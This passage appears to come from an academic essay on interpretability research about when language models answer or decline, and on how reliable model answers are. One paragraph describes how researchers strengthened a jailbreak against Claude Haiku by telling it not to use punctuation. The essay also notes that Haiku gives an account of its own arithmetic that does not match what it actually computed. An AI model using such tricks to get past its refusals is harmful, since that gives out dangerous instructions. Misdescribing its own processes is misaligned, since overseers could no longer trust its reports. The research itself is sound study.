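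They found these features in the pretrained model, but the features also affected the post-trained chat version. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could write to that feature, the model declined far fewer. They concluded that the feature is crucial to whether the model declines.

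Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the main effect but cast doubt on this conclusion. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%, but it pushed the feature far beyond any value it has on ordinary text. When they set the feature to a high but natural value at the last token of the name, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. An unnaturally high value at the same token raised the share by 12 points.

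They also paired questions about known and unknown names and copied a feature's value from one to the other. If the feature explained why the model declines one question and answers the other, copying it should have transferred most of the difference. Copying the unknown-name feature transferred about 12% of it and copying the known-name feature about 5%, and neither was clearly different from zero. The method can detect an effect, because when Che and Li swapped a set of features for singular and plural subjects in another small model, they transferred about 95% of the difference in which verb form it preferred.

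Another test used two names for the same thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the model's whole state at the end of the common name into the question with the other name recovered 10.6 points of that difference, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. So the state at that point contains information that helps the model answer, but little or none of it is in the feature that seemed to represent familiarity.

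Che and Li did not test Haiku, but Lindsey and colleagues also relied on strong interventions, so the same doubt applies to their account. However, they found the known-answer features active for Karpathy before intervening, which is some evidence that the features matter at their natural values.

### Diagnosing a fault

If we see only the answer about Karpathy, we can explain it in at least two ways. Haiku may have learned a false fact about who wrote the paper, or it may have guessed. A developer who wants fewer such errors should correct the fact if Haiku learned one, but get Haiku to decline more often if it guessed. The experiments favour a guess, though less clearly than they might seem to. Suppressing the known-answer features eventually made Haiku decline, but it also made Haiku less sure about Jordan, whose sport it knew. The fact that these features were only weakly active for Karpathy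 is better evidence. The developer could also check for a guess without looking inside the model by asking the question many times, since a guess is more likely to vary than a learned fact.

A diagnosis of one model may not apply to others. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They asked questions with known answers and others that nobody could answer from the information given. In each model they found a set of components, typically about 5% of them, that affected whether it began to answer or to say something like "I don't know". Components that favoured answering mostly acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining came later and were often too weak to change the outcome. In Haiku, by contrast, declining seemed to be the default. Both accounts may be correct, since the models, questions and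 methods differed, but a developer who applied either one to a new model might strengthen the wrong components.

Even a correct diagnosis does not tell a developer what to change. Nguyen and colleagues strengthened each group of components by moderate amounts:

| Components strengthened | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Those that favour declining | 41.5% | 19.7% |
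| Those that favour answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |

Suppose users ask both kinds of question equally often. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the three settings are about equally good, because the percentages in each row add up to between 61 and 63. If answering an unanswerable question is twice as bad as declining an answerable one, the weighted totals are 91.2, 80.9 and 104.6. Lower is better, so the developer should strengthen the components that favour declining. If answering an unanswerable question is half as bad, the totals are 46.8, 51.4 and 41.9, so she should strengthen the components that favour answering. She is again choosing an answer-or-abstain threshold, and she can't work out the right one from the diagram of the components.

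### Predicting mistakes outside the test

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which they add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku learned to give such explanations by imitating those in its training text, separately from learning to add.

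Both methods pass a test of the answers when they give 95, but they can fail on different sums. Suppose the rough estimate is sometimes off by 6. For 31 + 58, it might be 95. The nearest number ending in 9 is 99, so the model would answer 99 instead of 89. Someone who carries digits would be unlikely to make this mistake, because this sum has nothing to carry. A tester who believed Haiku's explanation might therefore concentrate on sums that require carrying and miss this error.

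The mechanism can also show where else a fault might appear. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in unexpected places, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Haiku predicted 1998. A fault in this feature could therefore cause wrong dates in bibliographies, which an arithmetic test would probably not include.

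In another case, the researchers used their findings to predict a new failure. A trick prompt had led Haiku to start answering a dangerous request, but the model stopped after one sentence. Features that respond to the start of a new sentence seemed to help it stop, so the researchers tried telling it not to use punctuation, and the trick worked somewhat better. This finding is equally useful to a developer who wants to train the model against such prompts and to someone who wants to write them to get dangerous instructions.

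Internal signals of error do not always work as well on new questions. *HalluSAE* (2026) describes a detector that looks for features associated with false answers, some linked to particular mistakes such as substituting one number for another. The detector scored 0.93 on questions like those used to train it and 0.80 on a different set, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It is still useful at 0.80, but a developer would have to test it on new kinds of question before relying on it, just as she would test the model's answers.

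An internal signal may also predict something other than whether an answer is right. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared four sizes of a Polish model on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Measures of how concentrated the network's activity was separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly at every size. But the models gave fully correct answers about just 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the famous athletes, from the smallest model to the largest. Some answers failed only because they were cut short, but even a more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. Familiarity with a name was therefore a poor guide to whether the model knew the facts. The internal measures did no better than a simple measure of uncertainty about the first token at telling right answers about famous athletes from wrong ones. Asking each question five times and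 checking whether the answers agreed worked better, and it required no access to the network's activations.

### Which process is reliable

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. But when model B answers "1868", it is at once answering a question about a chemist, answering a question about an obscure chemist, and subtracting an age from a year. Each of these processes has its own success rate, so we have to choose one before we can say whether the answer came from a reliable process. Philosophers call this the generality problem. If we choose a process as broad as "answering questions", a careful calculation and a wild guess get the same rating. If we choose one so narrow that it covers only this answer, its reliability is either 0% or 100%.

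A natural reply is to assess the process that actually produced the answer. We rarely know enough about a person's brain to do this, but researchers can sometimes do it for a network. Suppose that for five in eight obscure chemists, B subtracts the age given in an obituary from the date of death, and gets 90% of those years right. For the rest it has no obituary, so it picks a year that is common in its training text and is right 10% of the time. Its overall reliability is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 60%. A genealogist who knew which method had produced an answer could trust the calculated years and ignore the guesses. If she knew only the overall score, she would have to treat every answer as 60% likely to be right.

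In real networks, there is not always a single process to assess. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found that Haiku identified the state as Texas and its capital as Austin, but also used a shortcut that did not go through Texas. Beckmann and Queloz argue that models often combine sophisticated mechanisms with cruder ones, and that this affects how far we can trust the models. For instance, if the shortcut works only for well-known cities, we may learn little from Haiku's success with Dallas about how it would do with a small town.

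We can also describe the same process in more or less detail. For example, we can correctly say that Haiku answered 36 + 59 by adding, by combining a rough estimate with a last digit, or by looking up what 6 and 9 make. Williams and colleagues deny that a network must have one correct division into parts. They point out that researchers can find more or fewer features depending on the settings of their tools, and suggest judging a division by how well it helps people explain, predict or control the network. If they are right, reliabilists who look inside a network will find more processes to choose from, but won't learn which one makes a belief justified.

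We can choose a process once we know what the assessment is for. A developer who wants to repair B needs to know how reliable each part she can change is. The genealogist has to decide whether to copy a date into her family tree, so she should use the narrowest process she can recognise when she reads an answer. If B does not show which method it used, she should be 60% confident in the answer, even if the developer can see that it came from the method that is right 90% of the time.

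### What a model can do

We cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model could have done better. If the training text neither stated a chemist's birth year nor contained enough information to work it out, the model could get the year right only by luck. But it might still be able to say "I don't know". Since "ought" implies "can", we can then criticise it at most for answering, not for failing to give the right year.

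Mechanistic work can help establish whether a model could have declined to answer. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes from the four Polish models. A third of the questions were about invented people, but the models declined to answer only twice and hedged once. We can't excuse their answers about invented people by saying that the networks had no information to distinguish them from real athletes, because the networks' activity differed clearly between the two.

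As with truth probes, though, researchers may be able to read a signal that the network can't use. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places such as "Norlandia". A simple classifier could use the network's activations to separate these perfectly from real places. But when the researchers strengthened the difference between the two sets of activations, the model declined fewer questions rather than more. They also built a signal for uncertainty from the words that tend to begin cautious and confident answers. When they adjusted it slightly towards the signal that makes the model decline, the model declined 60% of the harder invented questions, up from 13%, and wrongly declined 1.8% of real ones. This was a small test by one company, but it suggests that the network could do more than it normally did.

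What a model can do also depends on what we allow someone to change. Gemma could not do this with its activations unchanged, but it could with a small change to them, and it might do better still after retraining. A limit on human memory excuses people as long as brains stay the same, but a network's limit stops being an excuse once a developer has the means to change it.

The same applies to Haiku's explanation of its sum. If it has no access to the features that computed the sum, we can't criticise it for failing to describe them. A developer could train a later version to describe them, if that is possible, or at least to say that it doesn't know how it added the numbers. Whether the developer should do so depends on what people use the explanations for. A child doing homework needs the school method, while an engineer tracing a mistake needs to know what the network did.

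### Repairs with and without an explanation

A sceptic can point out that researchers understand only a small part of what these models do. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. Even those diagrams cover only a fraction of the mechanism. For example, they take the behaviour of the attention heads as given. In the trick prompt, the features for new sentences seemed to act largely through the attention heads, so the diagram left out an important part of how Haiku stopped itself.

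The sceptic can add that developers often repair faults without understanding them. On Quine's engineering view, not understanding the fault is no objection to a repair that works. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, largely repaired a model's calibration by rescaling its scores, without knowing how post-training had distorted them.

Nguyen and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much the explanation adds. They trained a small classifier to read the components they had identified and decide whether the model should answer, and compared it with several alternatives. These are the average shares of correct decisions across the ten models:

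| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The model's own preference | 69.2% |
| A classifier that reads randomly chosen components | 69.4% |
| HaMI, a classifier that reads the network's full activations | 79.2% |
| A classifier that reads the identified components | 81.4% |

The choice of components mattered, since a classifier that read random ones gave almost no improvement. But HaMI achieved most of the same gain without requiring anyone to identify the components that affect the decision. The explanation therefore added about two percentage points over HaMI. It may be a little more useful than that to a developer who wants a classifier that reads fewer components.

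The classifier also reduced unnecessary refusals more than made-up answers. The share of answerable questions declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, while the reported figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions answered fell only from 29.6% to about 25%. This would please a developer who mainly wanted to avoid unnecessary refusals, but one who mainly wanted to prevent made-up answers might look for another fix.

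Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their classifier with retraining a model to decline. The closest comparison is Slocum and colleagues' work on planting false beliefs, where plain training on documents worked much better than editing the parts of the network associated with a fact. Che and Li cite a similar finding from 2023, that the parts of a network that seemed to store a fact were not always the best place to edit it, and work from 2025 in which steering with features sometimes did worse than changing the prompt.

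The calibration error was 0.018 after Zhao and colleagues overwrote ten components of a model, and 0.03 after Damani and colleagues retrained a model with a reward for calibration. Both methods can work, but these results do not show which is better, because they come from different models and questions. A fair comparison would have to use the same model. It would also have to test both methods on questions unlike those used to develop them, because the retrained model did much worse on other kinds of question. Finally, it would have to count the researchers' time spent finding the ten components and the computing needed to retrain the model.
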